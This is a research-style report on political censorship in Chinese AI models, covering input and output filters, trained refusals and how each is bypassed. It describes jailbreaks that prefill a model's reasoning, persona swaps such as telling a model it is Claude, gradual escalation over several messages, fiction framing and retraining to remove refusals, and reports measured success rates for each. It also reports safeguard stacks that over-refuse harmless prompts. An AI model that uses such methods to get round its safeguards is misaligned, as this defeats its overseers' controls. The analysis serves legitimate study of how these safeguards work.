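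The attack set consists of requests for help with authoritarian acts such as rigging an election, staging a coup, suppressing the opposition or persecuting an ethnic group. None of its eight categories covers censored history or criticism of the Communist Party. Developers in many countries train their models to refuse help with authoritarian acts, so the 74.5% figure may reflect general safety training more than Chinese political rules. It also cannot be combined with the 86.1% refusal rate for China, which comes from different requests.

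Liu and colleagues call the attack results preliminary. Two AI reviewers coded the responses, and their disagreements have not yet been resolved. The study also counts blocks by a provider's platform, such as Qwen's inspection errors, as refusals, so the rates do not show whether a trained refusal or any filter on the API stopped an attempt.

### Why the strictest models were not the hardest to get past

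How often a model refused at first had almost no relation to how well its refusals held up. Several Chinese models refused many requests but gave way easily, while Claude and Gemini refused fairly often on the attack set and were much more resistant.

The explanation from Wei and colleagues fits this pattern. The number of plain questions a model refuses reflects how many subjects its developer covered in training, while its resistance to rewording depends on how many ways of asking the training covered. A developer could pass an audit of plain questions by training on plain questions, but adding more subjects would not teach the model to recognise a subject it already refuses when it appears in a hypothetical.

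The conditional rate can also make a strict model look weaker than it is. Suppose one model refuses only the 20 worst of 100 requests, and an attack gets it to answer four of them, or 20%. A second model refuses the same 20 plus 60 milder ones, and the attack gets it to answer four of the 20 and 50 of the 60. Its conditional rate is 54 out of 80, or 68%, although it resists the attack equally well on the worst requests.

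This could make Gemini look more resistant than it is. In a separate set of 58 harmful political requests in English, Gemini refused only 20.7%, while Claude refused 87.9% and the Chinese models refused 79% to 97%. The evidence that Claude is both strict and resistant is therefore stronger than the evidence for Gemini.

Even Claude's advantage depends on language. The search recovered almost four times as large a share of Claude's refusals in Chinese as in English, and Gemini did no better than Qwen in Chinese. Liu and colleagues do not identify why the two American models are resistant. Possible explanations include broader training and filters on the service.

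Jailbreaks worked on GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 about as often as on several Chinese models, so weak refusals are not limited to China. Current training seems to often produce them, whatever the subject.

### More than 10,000 censored questions

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, tested the kind of content missing from Liu's attack set. They ran DeepSeek's R1 from its open weights, so their results reflect only the model's training, not the filters on DeepSeek's service.

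The researchers first collected questions on subjects that Chinese censors had removed from the internet. About 90% came from posts on Reddit and Twitter, and a language model wrote the rest. They discarded any question that any of three non-Chinese models flagged as harmful, then kept only those that R1 censored, which left 10,030 questions in English.

Only 2.7% of R1's censored replies were open refusals, and the rest were stock statements praising China or its policies. In both cases, R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes before an answer, as in the "thought suppression" that Cyberey and Evans observed.

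The jailbreak exploits this missing step. Naseh and colleagues wrote the first few words of R1's reasoning themselves, using a phrase with which R1 often begins on harmless subjects. If R1 still skipped its reasoning, they repeated the phrase. Like the cheerful acceptance in Wei's experiments, this opening makes the model unlikely to continue with a stock answer. The attack does not fit neatly into any of the three families, since it disguises nothing and gives the model no persona.

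The method bypassed the censorship on 97.86% of the questions. Of the 215 failures, 13 were open refusals. In the other 202, R1 reasoned about the question but then refused or gave a stock answer.

Little of this success is due to chance. In a separate test with 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects, so simply asking again would seldom get an answer.

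The quality of the recovered answers is less clear. Naseh and colleagues compared 600 of them with answers from R1-1776, a version of R1 that the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship. Two OpenAI models, used as judges, rated the jailbroken answers more accurate in 58% and 62.5% of cases. That suggests the jailbroken model still contained the facts, but the more accurate answer in a pair can still have errors.

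The attack also depends on knowing how a model marks its reasoning, which DeepSeek shows openly and some other developers hide. On DeepSeek's own service, an output filter would still check whatever the model wrote.

### Where R1's training did not reach

R1 handled some requests on sensitive subjects without a jailbreak. Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate 55 Wikipedia pages on such subjects and translated copies of 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They saw no censorship in either task. R1's training seems to have taught it to give the official account when asked directly about a subject, but not whenever the subject comes up. Similarly, the models in Liu's experiment labelled requests that they would not help with.

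The researchers also translated the 10,030 questions. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. The set contains only questions that R1 had censored in English, so the English rate is 100% by design and the test cannot show whether R1 is stricter in English or Chinese. The lower rates in Korean and Farsi suggest that the training covered those languages less well.

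The same unevenness appears in distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to distill R1 into six smaller models, which censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the 10,030 questions. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a similar result from July 2026. The company CTGT compared a Chinese model with a model distilled from it on 152 pairs of prompts and found that the censorship had not carried over. CTGT tested only one such pair of models and did not establish the reason.

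Censorship carries over to a new model when the training data includes examples of it. Naseh and colleagues added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning samples, then trained a small Qwen model on the mixture. With 30 such answers in the mixture, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. It scored about the same in mathematics and science as a model trained without them.

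Open refusals were even easier to teach. Training on ten stock answers led the model to censor 82% of the Taiwan questions, while training on ten copies of a single refusal sentence led it to censor 98.5%. A developer can therefore install a political refusal with very few examples. These results make it more plausible that a few thousand examples could have brought the Party line into Nvidia's Nemotron, as Aleph Alpha suspects.

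As the researchers added more training examples about Taiwan, the model also censored more questions on other sensitive subjects and began to skip its reasoning on unrelated science questions. They did not test the new refusals against jailbreaks, so the 98.5% refusal rate on plain questions is not evidence of robustness.

### Telling a model that it is Claude

In July 2026, news reports claimed that Chinese models drop their political limits when a user tells them they are Claude. Antipov (2026), *Секретный промпт превращает китайский ИИ в честного американского диссидента* ("Secret prompt turns Chinese AI into an honest American dissident"), a story on a Russian security news site, says in its subheading that the command removes Party filters in the main Asian models. But the story later says that the name change had almost no effect on Qwen and Kimi.

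Berczi and Kim (2026) ran the original test in *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, to find out whether some Chinese models had absorbed Claude's character from training on its answers. They gave seven models a new identity in one line of the system prompt, the instructions that a provider or developer places before the conversation. They then asked six factual questions on subjects restricted in China and collected 48 responses for each combination of model and identity.

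| Model | Uncensored answers, own identity | Uncensored answers, told it is Claude | Layer at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 17% | 85% | Mainly training; an output filter sometimes cut answers off |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 0% | 0% | Training, which produced the official account |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 0% | 0% | An input filter blocked 40 of 48 requests |

Only GLM became less restrictive. The filter in front of Kimi rejected most of the requests before the new name could affect the model's response. The eight that got through were all about Xinjiang, and Kimi answered them with the official line.

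Even without the name Claude, 62% to 81% of GLM's answers were uncensored when Berczi and Kim told it that a Western company had developed it, compared with 27% when they told it that the developer was in Beijing. GLM's answers seem to depend on which country's rules it infers apply. Ozerov's finding that Chinese models lean less toward Beijing when told that a US company is using them is consistent with this. The four Western models gave uncensored answers more than 95% of the time, even when told that they were GLM or DeepSeek.

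The rise from 17% to 85% is too large to attribute to chance, but it was measured on six questions and graded by one model, whose grades a second model largely confirmed. It also depends on access to the system prompt, which developers using the API can write themselves. On a public chatbot the provider writes it, so a user could only suggest the new identity in an ordinary message, which may have less effect.

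Qwen kept to the official account under every identity that Berczi and Kim tried. Of the role-play results on political content, theirs best separate the effect of a model's training from that of the filters. They also show that role-play can defeat one model's training without affecting another's.

### Fiction and conversations that escalate

The earliest reports of role-play and multi-turn attacks on DeepSeek's political limits date from the weeks after R1's release in January 2025, and they give examples instead of rates. For *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, Webster tested R1 on behalf of Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI systems. He used the reseller OpenRouter instead of DeepSeek's app, so the app's filters were probably absent. R1 censored about 85% of 1,360 prompts.

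Webster then ran automated attacks on the censored prompts. Several methods worked, including requesting fiction, setting the question in another country, asking for general historical background over several messages, and combining encoding with role-play. He concluded that the censorship was crude and easy to bypass but did not report how often each method succeeded.

Some of the refusals these attacks defeated came from ordinary safety training. Naseh and colleagues examined a public set of 1,156 prompts that appears to be Webster's and found that an OpenAI model also declined about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for help with harmful acts that happened to involve China, so an attack that succeeds on such a prompt may reveal nothing about political censorship.

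A contributor to the Internet Governance Project, a research group, had a longer conversation with R1 in Korean on 25 January 2025. He began by asking directly whether China could become a democracy and whether Xi Jinping was a dictator. R1 answered that democratisation was impossible, and that Xi had concentrated power but had the support of the Chinese people.

The researcher then escalated gradually, asking about the effects of the crackdown in Hong Kong, the odds of a successful invasion of Taiwan and the Party's problems, and the answers became more critical. When he asked how China suppresses the Uyghurs, R1 described camps, forced labour and family separation, and blamed the government. Finally, he asked it to explain Xi's "dictatorial behavior", and it listed the constitutional changes that extended his rule, the political use of anti-corruption campaigns and strict social controls.

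The model's own critical replies may have made further criticism more likely, because it processes the earlier messages again for each new reply. The researcher suggested that the model was learning during the conversation, but its parameters do not change while it answers.

The conversation cannot show how much the gradual approach contributed. The first question asked whether Xi was a dictator and the last assumed that he was, so R1 might have given the same list if asked the last question in a new chat. Using Korean may also have helped, since R1 censored fewer of Naseh's questions in Korean than in Chinese. The researcher does not say whether he used DeepSeek's app or accessed the model another way, so it is unclear whether any filter was checking the answers.

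A researcher could measure the effect of the earlier messages by asking the final question, in the same words, in many new conversations and comparing the answers with those at the end of many escalating ones. Running both tests on the open weights and on DeepSeek's service would also show how much of the resistance comes from training.

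## What survives when the model runs outside the provider's service

When someone downloads a model's files and runs them elsewhere, the model keeps its trained refusals and scripted answers but loses the filters, which run on the provider's servers. If the restaurant published its chatbot's files, a guest could run them at home without any check for the word "soup", but the model would still decline to give the recipe.

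Chinese law does not clearly close this gap. The Interim Measures exempt research and applications that do not serve the public in mainland China. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) found nothing in the Measures specifically about publishing model weights.

### Four ways to reach a model

| Where the model runs | The provider's filters | Political training |
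|---|---|---|
| The provider's app or website | Present | Present |
| The provider's programming interface (API) | Sometimes present | Present |
| A foreign host that runs the published files | Absent, though the host may add its own | Present |
| A private computer | Absent | Present until someone retrains the model |

In 2025, WIRED tested DeepSeek-R1 and found censorship in both the application and the model's training. A copy running locally wrote in its reasoning that it should "avoid mentioning" events such as the Cultural Revolution and focus on the Communist Party's positive side. When TechCrunch tried R1 on the American host Groq, the model answered a question about the Kent State shootings but refused one about Tiananmen Square in 1989.

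DeepSeek's own filters could not have caused either result. Both came from spot checks, but the much larger test by Naseh and colleagues, which also used the open weights, supports them.

People who say they run R1 at home are more likely to be running one of the small models distilled from it. The full version has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Naseh's team found almost no censorship in the distilled models when they asked in English, although Frank got mostly propaganda from one of them in Chinese. A test of "R1 on a laptop" is therefore weak evidence about the full model.

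### Server errors in the Taiwan benchmark

A foreign developer who uses a Chinese provider's API instead of its app can still run into a filter. The clearest example comes from *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, by Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament. In February 2026, Ko asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan, in Traditional Chinese and in English. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government, avoided a list of Beijing's phrases and did not evade the question.

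Alibaba's Qwen3 Max failed all ten questions in both languages, in two ways. For several questions, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "When is Taiwan's National Day?", the API returned an error. For others, the model wrote that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China. The errors suggest a filter, and the scripted answers probably come from training.

Ko infers that the filter stopped the questions before they reached the model, but a check on the answer could also have produced an error. The evidence that an API filter exists is stronger than the evidence for where it acts. According to anoni.net, SpeechMap, a public research project, had also recorded many API errors from Alibaba's commercial Qwen-Max in May 2025 and interpreted them as an extra layer of censorship.

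DeepSeek-R1 also failed every question, but Ko describes only scripted answers, with no server errors. The difference may arise because Ko reached all the models through the reseller OpenRouter, which can send a request for an open-weight model to any company that hosts it. Alibaba has not published the weights of Qwen3 Max, so requests for it would normally go to Alibaba, and outsiders cannot run their own copy to see how it answers without the filter. The closest comparison in the benchmark is Qwen 2.5 72B, an older open-weight model, which passed three questions in Chinese and two in English.

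The pass rates are less reliable than the errors. Under Ko's rules, an answer fails if it contains phrases such as "One China principle", even though a neutral explanation of Beijing's position might need them. The French model Mistral Large 3 passed only four questions in Chinese and three in English, so a low score does not by itself indicate Chinese political training.

Ko also argues that Chinese models did worse in English than in Chinese because their developers may have aimed propaganda at foreign readers, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek Chat showed the largest difference, passing five questions in Chinese and one in English. The four questions whose results differed all changed in the same direction, which would happen one time in eight if language made no difference. MiniMax M2, another Chinese model, did slightly better in English.

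### Retraining R1 to answer

Someone with the model's files can also change how it answers by training it on frank sample answers, using the same supervised fine-tuning that installs refusals. This works best if the model retains the withheld facts. Otherwise, the training data has to include them.

The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 in this way in 2025 and released the weights as *R1 1776*. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the company's account of how it built the training set:

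1. Human experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese authorities censor.
2. Perplexity built a multilingual classifier to recognise those topics.
3. It searched its users' questions for ones that the classifier flagged with high confidence. It included only questions that users had allowed it to train on, and removed those with personal information.

Perplexity used a classifier to find 40,000 prompts that the model should answer. A similar classifier could also serve as a political filter. The company then fine-tuned R1 on curated pairs of questions and answers, as the DeepLearning.AI article *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes.

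Perplexity tested the new model, R1 1776, on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. The company reports that R1 1776 is uncensored and about as good as R1 at mathematics and reasoning.

eWeek reports one of Perplexity's comparisons. Asked how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 discussed the risks to Nvidia, including Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

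An outside test by Naseh and colleagues was less favorable to the retrained model. Judges more often rated a jailbroken copy of the original R1 as the more accurate of the two. Retraining got the model to answer but apparently added no knowledge. The retrained model's practical advantage is that users don't need a jailbreak to get an answer.

Owners often compress a model by storing each parameter with fewer digits so that it fits on cheaper hardware, and R1 1776's page on Hugging Face lists 12 such versions. This rounding could in principle undo some of the small adjustments made in retraining and bring back some of the old behaviour. Anyone who relies on a compressed copy would need to test that copy, because results from the full model may not carry over.

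### Qwen before and after modification

In October 2026, two companies published measurements of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models before and after modification. Both companies also publish the modified models, so they have an interest in showing a large problem and an effective solution.

| Original model | Modified by | Test | Censored or slanted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Interpretic AI | 113 sensitive questions in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
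| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Hirundo | 500 questions written by Hirundo | 89.8% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Hirundo | The same 500 questions | 46.6% | 4.0% |

Interpretic used Pan and Xu's published questions and had another language model judge whether each answer was censored. The judge classified 98 of 113 answers (86.7%) from the original model as censored, and four from the modified one. According to anoni.net, Interpretic does not identify the judge or report any manual checks. It describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit". The 86.7% is not comparable with Pan and Xu's refusal rates, because they counted refusals across all 145 questions, while Interpretic measured censorship on the sensitive ones.

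Hirundo used behavioural unlearning, which is extra training meant to remove one habit while preserving other abilities. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports the figures for Qwen3.6, which count answers that were censored or aligned with the Party. Hirundo designed both the questions and the modification, so an outside test might find more remaining censorship.

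Even so, the drops are much too large to be due to chance, and they agree with Perplexity's account of R1. The exact rates are less certain. By 1 November, anoni.net had found no independent replication of either company's October results and no response from the Qwen team.

CBS News reported on 2 October that new research had found censorship and China-friendly narratives in Qwen (*Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*). That research may be Hirundo's study of Qwen3.6, which the company published that month, so it would be unsafe to count the two as independent evidence.

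### Does the slant disappear with the refusals?

Removing only a model's refusals would leave most of its political training in place. Eliminating all of R1's open refusals, for example, would still leave in place more than 97% of the censored replies that Naseh and colleagues collected.

The problem may be greater in newer models. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) argues that Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models both to refuse sensitive requests and to give positive information about anything related to China. Such positive answers can appear on subjects that a refusal test would never include.

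Removing a refusal can also expose bad information, as it did in Frank's experiment on Qwen3-8B. Interpretic warns users of its modified model that a substantive answer may be incorrect.

Retraining can reduce slant if the developer targets it directly. Hirundo's test combines censorship, bias and propaganda in one total. That total fell to 4.0% or less in both models, so most of the answers Hirundo defines as slanted must have disappeared. Perplexity's judges also looked for sanitised answers, but a frank answer can still contain errors.

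Whether a model still counts as slanted depends on what the tester treats as neutral. Ozerov counts an answer as leaning toward China if, among other things, it describes the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. *Introducing Arete-27B* (Nous Research, 2026) describes how the American developer retrained Qwen3.8-27B with the stated aim of reinforcing Western values and tested it on 803 prompts in seven value categories. Hirundo calls its own process "Westernization".

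A model can score well on such tests by switching from one government's viewpoint to another's. To find out whether it has become more accurate, a researcher would have to check its answers against established facts, including some that are awkward for Western governments.

Some Chinese models need less correction. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations and others.

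### Political training inside other companies' products

Many people use open-weight models without choosing to, because other companies build them into products. When a company retrains a model for an unrelated purpose, the model's political answers may stay the same, since nothing in the new training data corrects them. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some models retrained by Japanese companies kept Chinese political positions.

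The training can even end up in a new filter. On 29 November 2026, Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, published Hirundo's tests of decision models, small models that help determine what an AI system may answer, search or do. Many of them are built on Qwen. The tests compared requests about China with similar requests about other places:

| Decision model | Extra restriction for requests about China, in points out of 100 |
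|---|---|
| d3, vLLM Semantic Router | 23.1 |
| pplx-decider-v1.2, Perplexity | 16 |
| clef-flash, Cloudflare | 15.8 |
| Gemini Decision 1, Google | 5.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions, OpenAI | −0.2 |

Alibaba's filters stay on its servers, but an American company that uses Qwen to judge requests can unintentionally build a filter with some of the same political biases. Perplexity had removed such biases from R1 the year before. Google's score suggests that a small gap can also arise without Qwen.

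Hirundo released corrected versions of 17 decision models and reports that the gap shrank by 46% to 82% on 496 matched pairs of requests. A 16-point gap would shrink to between about 3 and 9 points. This reduction is much less complete than the drop in censored chatbot answers, although the two tests measure different things.

Luria also reports a possible effect on computer code. Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service many times, changing only the customer's name. Attacks broke into 70% of the apps built for a US defence contractor and 59% of those built for a Chinese one. Security instructions did not remove the US customer's disadvantage. After Hirundo modified the model, the main gaps were no longer statistically significant.

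Hirundo ran the model itself, so the difference must come from how the model responds to the customer's name, not from Alibaba's filters. It is less clear that political training is responsible, because the unlearning could have changed other behaviors too. Hirundo also chose the task with the clearest gap from a small sample of 11, so other programming tasks may show a smaller gap. Hirundo acknowledges that it cannot tell whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

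### Who can remove the training

Running the model elsewhere removes the provider's filters immediately and requires no special skill. Removing the political training takes data, computing power and some trial and error, and a method that works on one model may fail on another.

A small test published with *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA* illustrates this. A LoRA, or adapter, is a small set of added parameters that changes a model's behaviour while leaving the original ones fixed. After training on the same data, a model from the Qwen3.6 line passed all 18 questions on subjects the Chinese Communist Party censors, while Qwen3.8-27B passed only 12, up from 10 before training. Qwen3.8-27B still failed the questions on the Tiananmen crackdown and Tank Man every time. An adapter borrowed from the older model worked just as well on Qwen3.8-27B as the new one.

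Interpretic got a much better result on the same Qwen3.8 model, which suggests that the political training could be removed but needed a different method. The two tests used different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

Most users do not have to repeat this work, because they can download a modified model once one group publishes it. R1 1776's page showed 57,030 downloads in one month. Users still need to know that the modified version exists, have hardware or a host that can run it, and trust whoever made the changes. Interpretic has published neither a paper nor code for its edit, so users would have to test the model themselves to find out what else had changed.

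## What stacking the layers adds

On a public chatbot, a user has to get past the filters and the model's training in the same attempt. Several weak layers could therefore make a strong defence if they don't all miss the same requests.

Suppose a service has three layers, and each misses 10% of plainly worded forbidden requests. (All the numbers in this example are assumed.) If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so only 0.1% of these requests pass. Now suppose that users disguise 1% of forbidden requests and that 70% of the disguised ones defeat every layer. The table shows what happens to 100,000 forbidden requests, and what a fourth layer with the same weakness would change:

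| Requests | Sent | Pass three layers | Pass four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99,000 | 99 | 10 |
| Disguised | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |
| Total | 100,000 | 799 (0.8%) | 710 (0.7%) |

With three layers, nearly 90% of the requests that pass are disguised, although disguised requests make up only 1% of those sent. The fourth layer stops another 89 requests. If the provider instead kept three layers and halved the success rate of the disguises, it would stop another 350. Fixing a weakness that the layers share can therefore stop more requests than adding a layer.

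Extra layers also block more harmless messages. If each of three layers wrongly blocks 1% of them independently, the service blocks about 3%.

### Do real layers fail together?

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use a formula for the share of attacks that pass two layers when both check the same text:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of attacks that each layer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If both layers miss 10%, then 1% of attacks pass when ρ is 0 and 5.5% pass when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 1, 10% pass and the second layer adds nothing.

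Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, and attacked it with 100 requests from a general safety test. Their software added ordinary-sounding sentences to each request and kept searching for combinations that worked. One safeguard, a classifier filter, was far stronger than the rest, so they also tested the other six without it.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
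|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% |
| Best of the six weaker safeguards | 65% |
| All six weaker safeguards | 57% |
| Classifier filter alone | 3% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% |

Combining the six weaker safeguards did help, but less than separate tests had suggested. When the researchers attacked each safeguard alone, 47% of the requests got past every one. When they attacked all six together, 57% got through. Part of this gap may be luck, because the search is partly random and a request can fail against one safeguard on one day and succeed against the whole stack on another. None of the four pairs they tested did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair did alone.

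The safeguards tended to miss the same requests, but this doesn't prove that they share a technical flaw. Two separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model agreed on which requests were answered about as closely as any pair of safeguards did. Some requests are easier to get answered, with or without a safeguard.

The full stack was also nearly unusable, refusing 83 of 100 harmless prompts. The model alone refused eight, and the model with the classifier filter refused 26. The stack refused 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own, because some safeguards change the prompt or instructions the model receives.

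Vicuna is old and weakly trained, and the requests were not political, so the percentages may not apply to a Chinese chatbot. The classifier's effectiveness also depended on the attack. When a second language model rewrote the requests, 19% got through, although this attack used only a thirtieth of the search effort.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing dangerous material from a model's pretraining text and adding circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts the model's processing of forbidden subjects, protected better against some attacks than removing the material alone. Removing the material keeps the model from learning it, while circuit-breaking interferes with the model's use of it.

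### How filters and training help each other

Trained refusals are unreliable, and a filter can partly compensate. In their traffic study, Ablove and colleagues also noticed short replies in which the model itself declined to answer. They list 57 of them, 36 from DeepSeek. No question drew such a refusal in every run. When a model refused a question at least once, it did so in about three of five runs on average. DeepSeek, for example, sometimes refused to say what happened during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's economic campaign that ended in famine.

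Narrative steering was inconsistent too. Ablove's team asked Qwen in Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had been dismissed. In one of five runs, it denied the dismissal and described a normal rotation of officials. In the other four, it cited the dismissal and reports of an extramarital affair.

If a model refuses three times in five, a user who asks twice has a 64% chance of getting at least one reply that isn't a refusal. An input filter that recognises the question can prevent this, because it blocks the same text every time. An output filter that independently stopped 60% of the answers the model was willing to give would reduce the share of attempts that produce an answer from 40% to 16%.

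In the same study, the filters blocked more than 1,300 conversations and the model refused 57. These counts don't show that the refusals are unimportant, because the model can't refuse a message that the input filter has already blocked. The study was also about filters, and the researchers describe their observations about training as anecdotal.

When a model refuses, it writes no forbidden text that could leak, so training it to refuse leaves the output filter less to catch. Suppose the filter misses 20% of forbidden answers. If the model writes 100 of them, 20 reach users. If training cuts that number to 40, only 8 do.

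### How a helpful model defeats the output filter

The models in Ablove's study followed users' instructions to disguise sensitive words, which let the responses get past the output filters. Developers could train a model to refuse such instructions, but people also have innocent reasons to ask for abbreviations, code names and ciphers.

A misspelling in the user's message can defeat both the input filter and the trained refusal. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence that first cleans up each message by removing stray characters, standardising capital letters and correcting obvious typos. If the provider did this before running the input filter, the filter and the model would both receive the normal spelling. The clean-up would probably be less effective against Chinese homophones, because they are correctly written characters, and it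 would not remove a fictional setting.

### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its outer check

DeepSeek has published a direct comparison of a model with and without an outside layer. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's service has a "risk control system" that works in two steps:

1. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords.
2. If it finds a match, it sends the message and the answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which checks them against 11 safety standards. The system then decides whether to retract the exchange.

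The standards given to V3 include a caution that users may try jailbreaks, role-play or leading questions. DeepSeek tested the system on 1,120 risky questions, half in Chinese and half in English. It then tested the system on questions randomly combined with jailbreak templates from a collection of 2,232. An OpenAI model sorted the replies into safe answers, unsafe answers and rejections.

| Model | Unsafe, plain | Rejected, plain | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, jailbreak |
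|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |

Risk control removed about two thirds of R1's unsafe answers to plain questions and about 95% of its unsafe answers to jailbreaks. In this test, the jailbreaks that got past the model's trained refusals mostly failed against risk control. They may even have been easier to catch than plain questions, because jailbreak templates often contain long, suspicious instructions that could match the keyword list.

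This is good evidence that an outer layer can protect a weak model from ready-made jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that it can stop determined users. DeepSeek's templates were fixed, while a person who sees an answer disappear can reword the question and try again.

The design also has a weak point, because V3 reviews an exchange only if the user's message contains a listed keyword. If the list flagged 90% of bad exchanges and V3 caught 90% of those, the system would catch 81% and miss 19%. If two equally accurate filters each checked every exchange and their errors were independent, they would miss only 1%. A user who disguises the keywords may avoid the review, even if V3 could easily have recognized them.

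On plain questions, R1's unsafe answers fell by 16.7 percentage points, but its rejections rose by 21.7. The five-point difference means the system also replaced some answers that the evaluator would have considered safe. The test used only risky questions, so it doesn't show how often the system blocks ordinary ones.

Political content played little part in the test. Its 28 subjects included "threats to national security" and "cults and superstition", with 40 questions on each, but DeepSeek published no separate results for these two. None of the subjects was specifically about censored history or criticism of China's leaders.

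The 11 standards do require answers to follow "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", which could cover Chinese political rules. But the public service seems to have had other checks too. Ablove and colleagues saw it block some questions before the model answered, whereas the risk control system described in the report acts after an exchange. The 4.3% is therefore not an estimate of how often political jailbreaks succeed on DeepSeek's service.

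### The missing test on political prompts

No published study from 2026 appears to have tested the filters, the trained model and the complete service separately on the same political jailbreaks. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* acknowledges that its experiments cannot separate the layers, so its 74.5% recovery rate does not measure trained refusals alone. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* has a similar limitation.

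Outsiders may be unable to tell the layers apart in models without open weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the boundary between trained behaviour and outside filtering in such systems as "empirically opaque".

A few studies have isolated a filter's effect on plain text, mostly by accident. Spörer sent Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 financial questions along with extracts from company reports. Moonshot's own API rejected 20 as "high risk", but the model answered all 20 when he sent them through a reseller. The rejections therefore came from a check on Moonshot's direct route rather than from the model.

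Eight of these questions were about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Two were about Ralph Lauren, which had mentioned business disruption from the Hong Kong protests. Another six were about Nintendo, and Spörer found nothing politically sensitive in its report.

In *SeekerGym* (2026), a test of how thoroughly models gather information, Alibaba Cloud's filter blocked Qwen3-235B at every step on the Wikipedia articles about the Chinese leaders Jiang Zemin, Hu Yaobang and Li Peng. The filter was enough to stop the task, but the result doesn't show what the model would have written without it.

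Researchers could run the missing test on DeepSeek, since its weights are public. They would send the same plain and disguised political questions many times to both a private copy and the official service, and record the network traffic to see where the service blocked them. They would also need to confirm that both ran the same model version with the same instructions. Comparing the two success rates would show how much the filters add after a jailbreak has defeated the training.

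### Updating each layer after a new event

Political rules can change overnight, so the speed of updates matters as well as the accuracy of each layer. The table compares the layers by how they work, since providers publish little about how long their updates take:

| Layer | Work needed after a new event | Delay for the user | Main source of false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | Add a word or combination to the list | Almost none | Harmless text that contains the listed words |
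| Classifier filter | Collect examples and retrain, or edit the written policy if the filter uses one | Some, if the service holds text back for checking | A low threshold or a vague category |
| Trained model | Write examples, retrain and test the whole model | None from the refusal itself | Refusals that spread to related subjects |

A provider can update a word list within a day, as WeChat did after Xi's "loosen clothing" mistake. Retraining a classifier takes longer, but the provider can replace the classifier without changing the chatbot.

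Adding a refusal to the model itself takes little data, as Naseh's team found with Taiwan, but the provider then has to check what else the training changed. A provider that has published the weights can correct its own service, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

Weaknesses in training can also survive from one model version to the next, even when the attack that exploits them is public. *Security Stress Test*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that a DeepSeek-V3.2 jailbreak shared on social media worked unchanged on the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The test covered the model's general safeguards, so political refusals may have fared differently.

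A provider that can't wait for retraining can quickly edit the instructions it places before each conversation, but this may work poorly. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, an instruction that encouraged Vicuna to refuse raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 8% to 39% and did not reduce the success of the main attack.

Filters are more likely to wrongly reject a prompt as it gets longer. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) gave models up to 1,024 encyclopedia summaries in a single prompt. Z.ai's filter for GLM-5.3 rejected all of the largest prompts, and Moonshot's filter for Kimi K3 rejected most of them, although shorter prompts passed. If each summary had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a block, a prompt with 1,024 of them would have a 64% chance of rejection.

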